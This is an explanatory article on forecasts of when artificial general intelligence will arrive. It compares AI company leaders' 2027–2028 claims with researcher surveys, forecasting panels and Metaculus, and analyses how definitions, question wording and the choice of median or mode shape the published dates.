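# When will artificial general intelligence arrive? Researchers' estimates of 2035 and later against the AI companies' 2027–2028

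## What is being forecast, and where the two dates come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work, unlike systems built for a single job such as playing chess or reading X-rays. Researchers have hoped for it since the field began in the 1950s, and the companies that train the most capable general models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, now pursue it openly. Forecasts of its arrival matter because governments, developers and the public need to know how long they have to prepare. Popular accounts tend to say that the AI companies expect AGI in 2027 or 2028 and that researchers outside the companies expect it in 2035 or later.

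Each date summarizes many forecasts, made by people who predict different events and attach different probabilities to the years they name. Several of the best-known forecasters who favor 2035 hold no university post, and the large surveys of published researchers give medians in the 2040s or later.

### Definitions, from the lowest bar to the highest

Forecasters have no agreed test for AGI, so each sets their own standard. Any ranking of these standards is approximate, because some require great skill in one field and others require good skill in every field.

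The news site Cybernews used a lenient definition when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. It counted as AGI any system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks, including tasks outside its training, at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 22.3% of the respondents thought such a system already existed, and another 24.3% expected one within two years. The sample is small, and the lenient definition is probably one reason these shares are so high.

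The automated coder is a narrower milestone used by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which models how AI might speed up its own development, defines it as AI that can replace an AI company's entire coding staff. Under the definition in the group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The newer bar is arguably lower, because a company could have that preference while its AI still failed at some coding jobs.

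An automated AI researcher must be able to write code and also have what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, the ability to choose research directions, select experiments and learn from the results. The group's own version, the superhuman AI researcher, would make all human AI researchers obsolete. OpenAI's March 2028 target is for an automated AI researcher. Neither milestone is AGI, because such a system could still be useless for legal or sales work. Both appear in AGI forecasts because many forecasters expect AI that does AI research to lead to the remaining abilities soon afterwards.

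OpenAI defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", as quoted in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025). *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, uses a similar definition. "Most" could mean anything from just over half of such work to nearly all of it. The essayist Scott Alexander uses a more precise threshold for a narrower range of work, AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

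The forecasting platform Metaculus has a four-part test that is hard to place in the ranking. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the test includes general robotic ability, which makes it harder to pass than a test of office work, but omits long projects and original scientific insight, which makes it easier. A system could pass and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has described it as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", and elsewhere as systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Both descriptions set a much higher standard than "most economically valuable work", but neither is precise enough to settle whether a given system qualifies.

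Precision is the strength of the definition in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and of superforecasters, people with a proven record in scored forecasting tournaments. Its AGI is a commercially available system that meets two criteria:

- It can outperform "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in that occupation.
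- Running it costs no more than five times the equivalent human labour.

A footnote on the same page defines AGI differently, as a commercial system that beats "top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". This raises the human standard from the 90th percentile to the top and drops the cost limit, which may be why reports of the definition differ. The institute asked when more than half of its panellists would agree that AGI exists, so forecasters also had to allow for the time needed to reach agreement.

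The AI Futures Project similarly defines AGI in its members' forecasts as a system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

The two most demanding definitions come from the AI Impacts surveys, the largest of published AI researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) defines high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". This includes physical tasks, and the machines must be cheaper than people, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute's definition allows them to cost five times as much. Full automation of labour is the point when machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, the survey told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption.

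Survey respondents put high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour decades apart, although the two are almost the same event in principle, since an occupation is made of tasks. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation by 2116. The latest round, with answers from December 2024, gave 2042 and 2098, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The first survey, described in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), also showed a large gap, with respondents putting full automation 122 years away.

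Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. They suggest that respondents may have pictured physical work when asked about occupations, or may have been influenced by first considering truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one. Respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction. Sarma and colleagues make that mistake when summarising the survey, describing full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment, which the question ruled out. The answers for the two nearly synonymous terms differed by 56 to 69 years, several times the gap between 2027 and 2035.

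### How a forecast is stated

A careful forecast gives, for every year t, the probability F(t) that the event has happened by the end of that year. F(t) starts low and rises, but it may never reach 100%, because the event may never happen. The median is the year in which F(t) passes 50%. The most likely year, or mode, is the one with the largest increase, F(t) − F(t−1).

Forecasts of AGI are lopsided, which puts the median later than the most likely year. AGI cannot arrive before today, but it could arrive in 2060 or 2150. These late dates form a long right tail, in which each year has little probability but the total is large. The median has half of the probability on each side, so the tail makes it later without moving the peak. In a log-normal curve, a common choice for waiting times, the median is exp(σ²) times as far from the present as the mode (the most likely date), where σ measures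 the spread. If σ = 1 and the median is ten years away, the most likely date is less than four years away.

Real forecasts have this shape, and in some it is extreme. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave the automated coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The probability takes five years to rise from 10% to 50%, but more than fifty to rise by the same amount again.

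Confusing the two statistics has caused public misunderstanding. In April 2025 Lifland, his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed story in which AI overtakes people in that year. *Introducing AI 2027*, the announcement on Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that 2027 was Kokotajlo's most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median had already slipped to 2028. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast case. When the group released a new model that December, several newspapers compared the old most likely year with the new model's central estimate and reported a long delay. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) corrects them by comparing medians. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI had moved from 2028 to December 2030, and Lifland's from 2031 to the start of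 2035.

Reports of a forecast can also leave out its conditions. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050, assuming that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave that assumption an 80% chance. Multiplying 80% by the 50% chance that a median implies gives about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, which is a rough figure because both inputs are medians of separate answers. The experts' unconditional median is therefore later than 2050, the year usually quoted.

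For these reasons, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends replacing the single median with two points on the curve. Combining the 2023 survey's task and occupation questions gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

### One forecast that holds both dates

Alexander's own forecast, in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, is a 25% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2027, a 50% chance by 2034 and a 75% chance by 2045.

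Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045, with the remaining 25% covering later dates and never. His post is undated but later than *AI 2027*, so the first 25 percentage points cover less than three years, an average of more than eight points a year. The average falls to about 3.6 points a year between 2027 and 2034, and to about 2.3 between 2034 and 2045. His forecast is therefore most concentrated in the period up to 2027, although its median is 2034. A reporter could truthfully write either that Alexander sees a serious chance of AGI by 2027 or that he expects it around 2034.

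He bases the early part of the curve on measured progress. The length of the tasks AI can complete is growing exponentially, and he thinks the trend crosses human level towards the early end of his range. AI that improves itself could bring the date even closer. The later part of the curve allows for obstacles such as AI's poor memory and limited ability to learn on the job, or a shortage of computing power from about 2028. The probability he gives to dates after 2045 mostly reflects the chance that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything".

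Alexander also separates ability from use. He gives even odds that less than ten years will pass between AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI that does half of them. Adding ten years to his date for ability puts widespread use somewhere in the 2040s, though medians do not strictly add. His forecast therefore gives dates about a decade apart, depending on whether AGI means a capable system or a transformed economy.

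### Who says 2035

In a short undated item on an AI news site, Peter Smith says agreement is growing around 2035 and cites three people. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said on a podcast that AGI is "still a decade away". Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, built a probability model with a median of 2035 and about a one-in-three chance that AGI will not have arrived by 2040. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that superintelligence could come in "a few thousand days"; three thousand days is a little over eight years.

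This is weak evidence of a consensus among researchers. None of the three is an academic. Altman was speaking of superintelligence, a higher bar than AGI, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites the same remark as evidence for short timelines. Karpathy's "decade" means 2035 only if counted from 2025, and such round numbers deserve some suspicion. Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom observed in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a survey paper that first appeared about ten years earlier, that predictions tend to cluster around "in 25 years or so" no matter when they are made.

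Independent forecasters and modellers provide better support for a date around 2035. In January 2026, Lifland's median for AGI was the start of 2035, though a later update from his group, the AI Futures Project, moved its dates slightly earlier. Metaculus gave 2033 in February 2026, and GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, gives 2034 with its median settings. Sarma and colleagues also place the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s. These sources overlap, however. Alexander's estimate of 2034 adds little independent weight to Lifland's 2035, because he writes that he mostly defers to the group and sides with Lifland's later numbers.

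"2035 or later" accurately describes the large surveys of researchers mainly because their medians fall after 2035. The four rounds of the AI Impacts survey gave medians of about 2061, 2060, 2047 and 2042 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave 2050 for their own definition. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and, by 80,000 Hours' reading, a 25% chance by the early 2030s.

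### Who says 2027 or 2028

The 2027–2028 dates attributed to the AI companies come mainly from Anthropic and OpenAI. The AI Futures Project, reviewing expert opinion in December 2025, wrote that people building the technology tend to be more bullish and that "the most extreme among them (Anthropic and OpenAI) say things like 2027 and 2028". Much of the evidence is statements by Anthropic's Amodei. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* quotes him at the World Economic Forum in Davos naming "2026 or 2027", and Hastings-Woodhouse reports that he is confident of very powerful capabilities within two to three years, which from 2025 means 2027 or 2028. OpenAI's firmest date is its March 2028 target, which is for automated research.

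Other company leaders' forecasts fall outside the range. In the same period, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind estimated three to five years, which extends to 2030. Elon Musk of xAI expected AI smarter than any single human by the end of the year, apparently 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that the release of its GPT-6 Astra model might begin the AGI era, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article.

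*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' warnings of imminent superintelligence. Differing definitions cannot explain all of this gap between companies and experts. Amodei's description is among the more demanding but comes with one of the earliest dates, and Kokotajlo and Lifland share a definition and a model but still differ by about four years.

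| Forecaster | Event | Date given | When stated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Probably January 2025 | Gizmodo |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | AGI, undefined | Three to five years | By October 2025 | Hastings-Woodhouse |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AI equal to top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Median December 2030 | January 2026 | AI Futures Project |
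| Metaculus | Four-part test, including robotics | Median 2033 | February 2026 | 80,000 Hours |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | Median 2034 | Undated, after April 2025 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Eli Lifland | Same as Kokotajlo | Median January 2035 | January 2026 | AI Futures Project |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AGI, undefined | Median 2035 | Undated | Smith |
| Andrej Karpathy | AGI, undefined | "A decade away" | Undated | Smith |
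| Published AI researchers | HLMI: every task, better and more cheaply | Median 2042 | December 2024 | Portfolio |
| Panel of AI experts | 90th-percentile professional in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Published AI researchers | Full automation of labour: every occupation | Median 2098 | December 2024 | Portfolio |

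## Surveys of AI researchers

Since at least 2009, surveys have asked AI experts when machines will match people. For *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom sent a brief questionnaire to four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. They asked how likely high-level machine intelligence was within given periods, and how soon superintelligence would follow. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Because the survey covered only four groups, the results depended heavily on which ones the organisers chose.

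AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, tries to avoid that problem by writing to everyone on certain publication lists. It ran its survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly the same questions each time. The results are the main evidence for what published AI researchers expect.

### From one person's answers to a group's date

Until 2022 the team invited authors from two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it added three more conferences and a journal. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team writes to every author whose address it can find, offers payment (around $50 in recent rounds) and describes the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people with strong views on AI risk have less reason than others to take part.

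Chance then decides which questions each person sees. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns all tasks, and 774 answered the one about full automation of labour, which concerns all occupations. Chance also decides the form of the question:

- Half the respondents get fixed probabilities. They say in how many years the chance of the event will reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
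- The other half get fixed years. They give the probability that the event will happen within 10, 20 and 40 years, or 10, 20 and 50 for full automation.

Each respondent gets the same form of question throughout the survey. Either form gives three points on that person's probability curve. Someone who answers "5, 20 and 50 years" means that F(5) = 10%, F(20) = 50% and F(50) = 90%, where F(t) is the probability they assign to the event happening within t years of the survey.

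Next, the analysts fit a full curve to each person's answers, using a gamma distribution with shape k and scale θ. For each respondent they choose the k and θ that minimize the sum of (pᵢ − F(tᵢ))², where pᵢ is the probability the respondent gave for tᵢ years and F(tᵢ) is the curve's value there. A curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points, so most of the fitted curves miss at least one answer slightly.

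Finally, the analysts average all the respondents' curves at each date. For N respondents, the group's probability at date t is (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F_N(t)) / N, and the published date is the year this average passes 50%. If three people put the chance of HLMI by 2035 at 80%, 5% and 2%, the group's figure is 29%, even though two of the three think HLMI by then is very unlikely.

Averaging the years would work much worse than averaging the probabilities. In the 2023 data, the median answer for a 50% chance of HLMI was 20 years, but the mean was 1,310 years because a few respondents entered enormous numbers. Probabilities must fall between 0% and 100%, which limits how far one extreme answer can shift the average.

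### The four rounds

Grace and colleagues report the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio those for the fourth.

| Answers collected | Respondents analysed | Response rate | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Somewhat above 15% | 2061 | 2136 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
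| December 2024 | 1,580 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The forecast date for HLMI barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in little more than a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. Grace and colleagues checked whether the shift could come from differences in who took part. Among respondents who received fixed probabilities, the difference between 2022 and 2023 was very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0001). The change in venues does not seem to explain it either, since the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held similar opinions to the other respondents.

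Forecasts for particular tasks moved much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys had 32 tasks in common, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. Their expected dates moved earlier by an average of one year, though eleven moved later. The two changes are not strictly comparable, because a task already expected within ten years cannot move much earlier. Still, researchers seem to have revised their general view of AI more than their forecasts for particular tasks.

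AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* describes the latest round as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, but the organisation's own list gives 2,778 respondents for the 2023 round. According to Portfolio, the team sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at the six venues in 2023. It analysed 1,580 of the 2,052 replies after removing people it had invited by mistake.

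AI Impacts thinks this round's sample probably under-represents researchers at the frontier companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues on its list. If these researchers share their employers' public optimism, a fuller sample would have given an earlier date than 2042. But the sample does include some people who work in industry, so the survey does not measure only opinion outside the companies.

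The answers were also 21 months old when AI Impacts published them in September 2026. The 2042 estimate therefore reflects what researchers thought in December 2024. Their opinion has probably changed since then, as the HLMI date had moved by five years in the 14 months between the previous two rounds.

### One survey, six dates

The October 2023 round supports a wide range of central dates, depending on which answers an analyst uses and how they are combined.

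| Answers used | Central date |
|---|---|
| HLMI, from respondents who named years | About 2040 |
| Respondents' estimates of progress so far, extended at a constant rate | About 2042 |
| HLMI, both forms of the question | 2047 |
| HLMI, from respondents who gave probabilities | About 2057 |
| HLMI and full automation pooled, using the median curve | 2073 |
| Full automation, both forms of the question | 2116 |

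The gap between tasks and occupations is the largest, and it was still 56 years in the 2024 round. *ai impacts survey december 2023 edition*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises the same pattern in the 2023 answers. Taken literally, those answers imply that AI would be better than people at everything while some occupations remained impossible to automate for several generations, even with AI doing the research.

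Respondents also estimated how likely it was that, within 30 years of HLMI, AI would be vastly better than humans at all professions. The median answer in 2023 was 60%, yet the same survey's date for full automation falls 69 years after its date for HLMI. The two figures are not exactly comparable, because one is a median answer and the other comes from averaged curves, but they are hard to reconcile.

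Whether a survey asks for years or for probabilities makes a smaller difference, of 17 years. Tom Adamczewski's 2024 reanalysis for AI Impacts shows the effect in the raw answers, before any curve-fitting. Respondents asked when the chance would reach 50% typically said in 20 years. Those asked for the chance within 20 years typically said 30%, and reached 50% only at 40 years. One possible cause is that respondents given fixed probabilities must name a year for a 90% chance even if they suspect the event will never happen, while those given fixed years can enter a low probability.

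The published estimate of 2047 combines the answers of these two groups. It would have been 2040 if the team had asked everyone for years, and 2057 if it had asked everyone for probabilities. The survey doesn't show which question format better reflects what respondents believe.

The estimate of about 2042 comes from an indirect question. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own research area had covered since they began working in it. Extending that rate gave a median of 19 more years. The calculation makes the estimate later by ignoring acceleration, which 60% of respondents had noticed in their own areas. It also describes a typical area, which makes the estimate earlier because HLMI requires human-level performance in all areas.

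Despite these differences, forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023 whether the question asked about HLMI or full automation. Even the respondents who gave probabilities in 2023, the more cautious half, put HLMI 34 years away, compared with 37 years for the whole 2022 sample. The surveys are therefore better evidence that researchers' timelines have shortened than evidence for any particular year.

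### What the reanalysis changed

Adamczewski made three changes to the calculation. He replaced the gamma curves with more flexible curves that pass through all three of each respondent's answers, took the median of the curves at each date instead of the mean, and pooled the task and occupation questions with equal weight.

The new curves barely changed the group's result, although by his informal estimate the gamma curves had fitted more than 15% of respondents very badly. In some cases, the gamma curve did not reflect one of the three answers at all.

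The date of 2073 results from the pooling, since Adamczewski's methods gave almost the same 50% years as the original methods when he kept the two questions apart. He pooled them because papers citing the survey tended to report only the earlier date, the one for HLMI. Of the seven early papers he found that gave a date for HLMI or full automation, six gave only HLMI and the seventh gave both. Readers who see only the HLMI date can't tell that a similar question led to an answer some seventy years later. But pooling hides this disagreement inside a date that neither question produced, and Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in it.

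Using the median instead of the mean mostly affects the two ends of the curve. In the fixed-year answers, the mean probability of HLMI within ten years was 18.3% and the median was 10%. At least 15% of respondents gave a probability of 50% or more, which raised the mean considerably. At late dates, a minority who doubt that HLMI will have arrived even by then lower the mean. The median curve therefore starts lower, rises more steeply and ends higher.

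This matters for the companies' early dates. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 in the 2023 survey comes from the averaged curve, so a minority with very short timelines contributes much of it. The median researcher gave HLMI by 2027 a lower chance. Adamczewski does not claim that the median is the correct choice, and rates his confidence that it improves on the mean as "very low". He also considered averaging odds, which some statisticians recommend, but the method failed because so many respondents had entered 0% or 100%.

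Any method of combining the forecasts hides a great deal of disagreement. On the pooled question, a quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048 and another quarter gave more than 60%. On full automation by the end of the century, answers cluster near 0% and near 100%, so the average falls in the middle, where few respondents placed their estimates.

### Who answers, and how much they know

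In 2023, 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted did not take the survey, and in 2024 about 90% did not. If the people who answered had different expectations from the rest, the published dates could misrepresent the field's views. Sarma and colleagues are concerned that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve, which would make the dates too early.

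Grace replies in the FAQ that the response rate is ordinary for a survey of this size. Hamilton's 2003 analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but the team used it to estimate a rate of about 10% for an invitation list as long as theirs. She adds that 95% of respondents in 2023 finished the survey, and that only around 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any.

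These replies mostly defend the survey's findings on the risk of human extinction, which have attracted more criticism than the dates. They also address bias from people who dropped out of the survey better than bias from people who never began it. When 5% of respondents drop out, even the worst assumption about their opinions can move a median only slightly. The 85% who never began could move it much further, because they are a far larger group and could hold almost any view.

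The team found one response bias that affects the dates. People who took their first degree in Asia were only 84% as likely as the average invitee to respond, and in every round up to 2023 they expected HLMI significantly sooner than people who studied in North America. Correcting for this would make the forecast date earlier, whereas Sarma and colleagues' concern implies that it should be later. It is unclear how much the date would move.

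AI researchers may also lack skill at forecasting. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody can have a record of correct AGI forecasts, since AGI has not arrived, so knowledge of AI does not guarantee accuracy about its timing. Grace and colleagues accept much of this. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and cite research in which specialists forecast poorly in their own subjects. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This supports the team's claim that enthusiasts did not dominate the sample, but it also means that most of the answers came from people who had not thought extensively about the question.

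The main argument for the surveys is that the average of many poor guesses can be quite accurate if their errors cancel out. But the wording effects push most respondents the same way, so a larger sample doesn't remove them. The 2023 survey had 1,714 answers on HLMI, enough to measure average opinion precisely, yet changing the form of the question moved the date by 17 years.

Grace's other defence is that AI policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and that the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than the unstated guesses of whoever is making the decision. She claims no more than that, and the FAQ, which calls the experts' predictions "inconsistent and unreliable", recommends treating them as rough estimates.

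### The Cybernews poll

Cybernews polled 103 researchers from 1 to 9 October 2026. Of these, 48 thought that AGI already existed or was at most two years away, and another 20 expected it in three to five years, according to Playtech. The median estimate therefore falls between 2029 and 2031, much earlier than the AI Impacts median of 2042. This could suggest that researchers have moved most of the way to the companies' view in under two years.

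The definitions rule out that conclusion, because Cybernews set a much lower bar for AGI than AI Impacts did for HLMI, which includes physical work and requires the machines to be cheaper than people. Someone impressed by current chatbots could, without contradiction, tell Cybernews that AGI is here and AI Impacts that HLMI is 16 years away. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* interprets the "already exists" answers as a sign that researchers still disagree about what AGI means.

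Answers to the poll depended heavily on the definition. Cybernews also asked about artificial superintelligence, which would considerably surpass the best human experts across many intellectual fields. The share who thought the system already existed fell from 22.3% for AGI to 5.9% for superintelligence, and the share who thought a fundamental breakthrough was still necessary rose from 52.4% to 69.6%. The same people answered both questions in the same week, so the difference must come from the more demanding definition.

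The samples also differ. AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from six leading venues, while Cybernews counted anyone who had published or contributed to papers on AI, including unreviewed preprints. Even if the 103 respondents were a random sample of such people, the 22.3% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Only 20 respondents said that current methods are sufficient for AGI, so at least three of the 23 who believed that AGI already existed did not choose that answer.

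Cybernews asked people to pick a time bracket and did not collect probabilities, so its results can't be compared with the AI Impacts curve. The two sets of answers were also collected 22 months apart. Researchers may well have come to expect HLMI sooner in that time, as they did between the earlier rounds, but measuring the change would require asking the same population the HLMI question again.

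## Forecasting panels and prediction platforms

Measuring a change in opinion requires asking the same people the same question more than once. Forecasting panels do this at set intervals, while prediction platforms let members revise their answers at any time. Both also define in writing, before anyone answers, what would count as AGI and how to decide whether it has arrived.

Many of them also score their members. Under the Brier score, a common method, a forecaster loses (p − x)² points on each question, where p is the probability given and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect to lose 0.21 points by answering 70%, and 0.25 by answering 50% or 90%, so forecasters do best on average by answering honestly. Scores over many questions also show who forecasts well. Sarma and colleagues cite research in which the combined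 forecasts of skilled generalists match or beat those of experts on well-specified questions.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. Its experts include AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, so it represents opinion from inside the companies as well as outside. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public answer alongside the experts.

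In the eighth round, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, experts gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming AGI arrives before then, their median year was 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that, on the same assumption, they gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave the same 80% chance of AGI before 2100 and a conditional median year of 2047.

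Multiplying the experts' chance for each date by 80% gives the unconditional chance:

| Year | Experts' chance, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Unconditional chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 0.80 × 25% = 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 0.80 × 50% = 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 0.80 × 75% = 60% |

The experts' unconditional median is the year in which the right-hand column would reach 50%. The conditional chance would then be 62.5% (50% divided by 0.80), halfway between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065. A straight line between those years gives 2057 or 2058. The experts' chance of AGI by 2035 is below 20%. For the superforecasters, multiplying by 0.80 gives a 40% chance by 2047, so their unconditional median is also later than the published year.

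Multiplying the medians of separate answers can produce a large error. Suppose three panellists put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 95%, 80% and 30%, and the chance of it coming by 2050, if it does arrive this century, at 90%, 20% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panellists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 86%, 16% and 15%, with a median of 16%. Multiplying medians is exact only if the panellists rank in the same order on both questions, with those who think AGI most likely this century also expecting it soonest. That is plausible as a tendency, so 40% is probably a fair estimate.

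The institute can score AGI forecasts even without a clean test because it asks whether panellists will later agree that AGI exists, but questions of this kind can mislead. In an earlier round, it asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would say that AI progress had been rapid, then reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress. The blogger titotal described the mistake in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*. Someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance, and expects nearly everyone to recognise it if it comes, should still guess that the share will be close to zero. The institute corrected its report and said that the main findings stood. The mistake doesn't affect the AGI question, where the institute asks for a probability.

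Because the institute surveys the same people again, it can tell whether results changed because people changed their minds or because the sample changed, which the AI Impacts surveys can do only indirectly. In both mid-2025 and spring 2026, it asked how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, on a ten-point scale where 8 means a technology of the century, such as electricity. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. About three-quarters of the participants changed their answer by no more than one point.

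The experts also disagreed widely, which the medians don't show. Across all the panel's questions, Murphy and colleagues attribute roughly half of the variation in expert forecasts to each person's own uncertainty and half to differences between people, so knowing which expert to trust would remove only about half of it. A quarter of the experts gave at least an 81% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30% or less.

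Even the agreement between experts and superforecasters is weaker support than it looks, because panellists gave conflicting reasons. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the two groups made similar forecasts on most questions, but some panellists wrote that a financial bubble was driving the rush to build data centres, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without extra staff.

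### Metaculus and its two tests

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus, which has two long-running questions about AGI. The easier one is when the first "weakly general" AI will appear. To qualify, a single system must pass for human in a typed conversation, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American university entrance exam) and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*.

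The harder question is about the "first general AI system". Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a betting market that copies that question's rules, describes a two-hour conversation using text, images and audio, in which judges try to identify the machine. The system must also assemble a model car from written instructions, answer exam questions across many subjects and solve programming problems.

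The median dates come from two Metaculus questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) and *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), and from later readings of both. Brackets show the dates for a 25% and a 75% chance.

| Reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026–June 2030) | July 2032 (November 2027–December 2041) |
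| February 2026 | – | 2033 (25% by 2029) |
| June 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026–March 2032) | – |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| Undated, probably later | September 2027 (September 2026–November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028–October 2036) |

The last reading is undated, but it is probably the newest, because the easier question had 682 comments by then, compared with 617 when Metaculus gave June 2028. If so, forecasters have recently shifted their forecast for the harder milestone to a date almost two years earlier.

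The median forecast for the easier milestone moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026. This may reflect only the passage of time rather than growing doubt. The August 2025 forecast gave a 25% chance of success by January 2026. When that month passed without success, a forecaster who had learned nothing else should have discarded that 25% and moved the median to the date at which the old forecast reached 62.5% (25% plus half of the remaining 75%). A straight line between the old forecast's median and its 75% date puts that in November 2028. The actual June 2026 median was slightly earlier.

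This may explain why the platform's forecasts seemed to differ from those of individual forecasters. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) compares published forecasts by well-known researchers and forecasters, and finds that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. Most of those who revised a date during 2025 had moved it later.

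An easier test accounts for part of the difference in dates. On Metaculus itself, the two questions' dates were about five years apart in August 2025 and are about three years apart in the newest reading. The September 2027 date matches the companies' forecasts, but it is for a system that might be unable to do most office jobs. Sarma and colleagues expect platforms' dates to be too early for AGI as most people understand it, because a forecasting question needs a target narrow enough for someone to judge whether it has been met.

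Differences between the tests don't fully explain the gap between the forecasts. Metaculus's harder question requires robotics, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition leaves out, yet the question's newest median is 27 years earlier than the experts' unconditional median. In the institute's 2022 tournament, described in a post it wrote with Rose Hadshar, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other. According to 80,000 Hours, the 33 superforecasters who considered AGI gave a median 25% chance of it arriving by 2048, even using Metaculus's definition. They were cautious partly because most people had not yet used a capable chatbot. But Metaculus also attracts people with an unusual interest in AI, who may expect AGI sooner.

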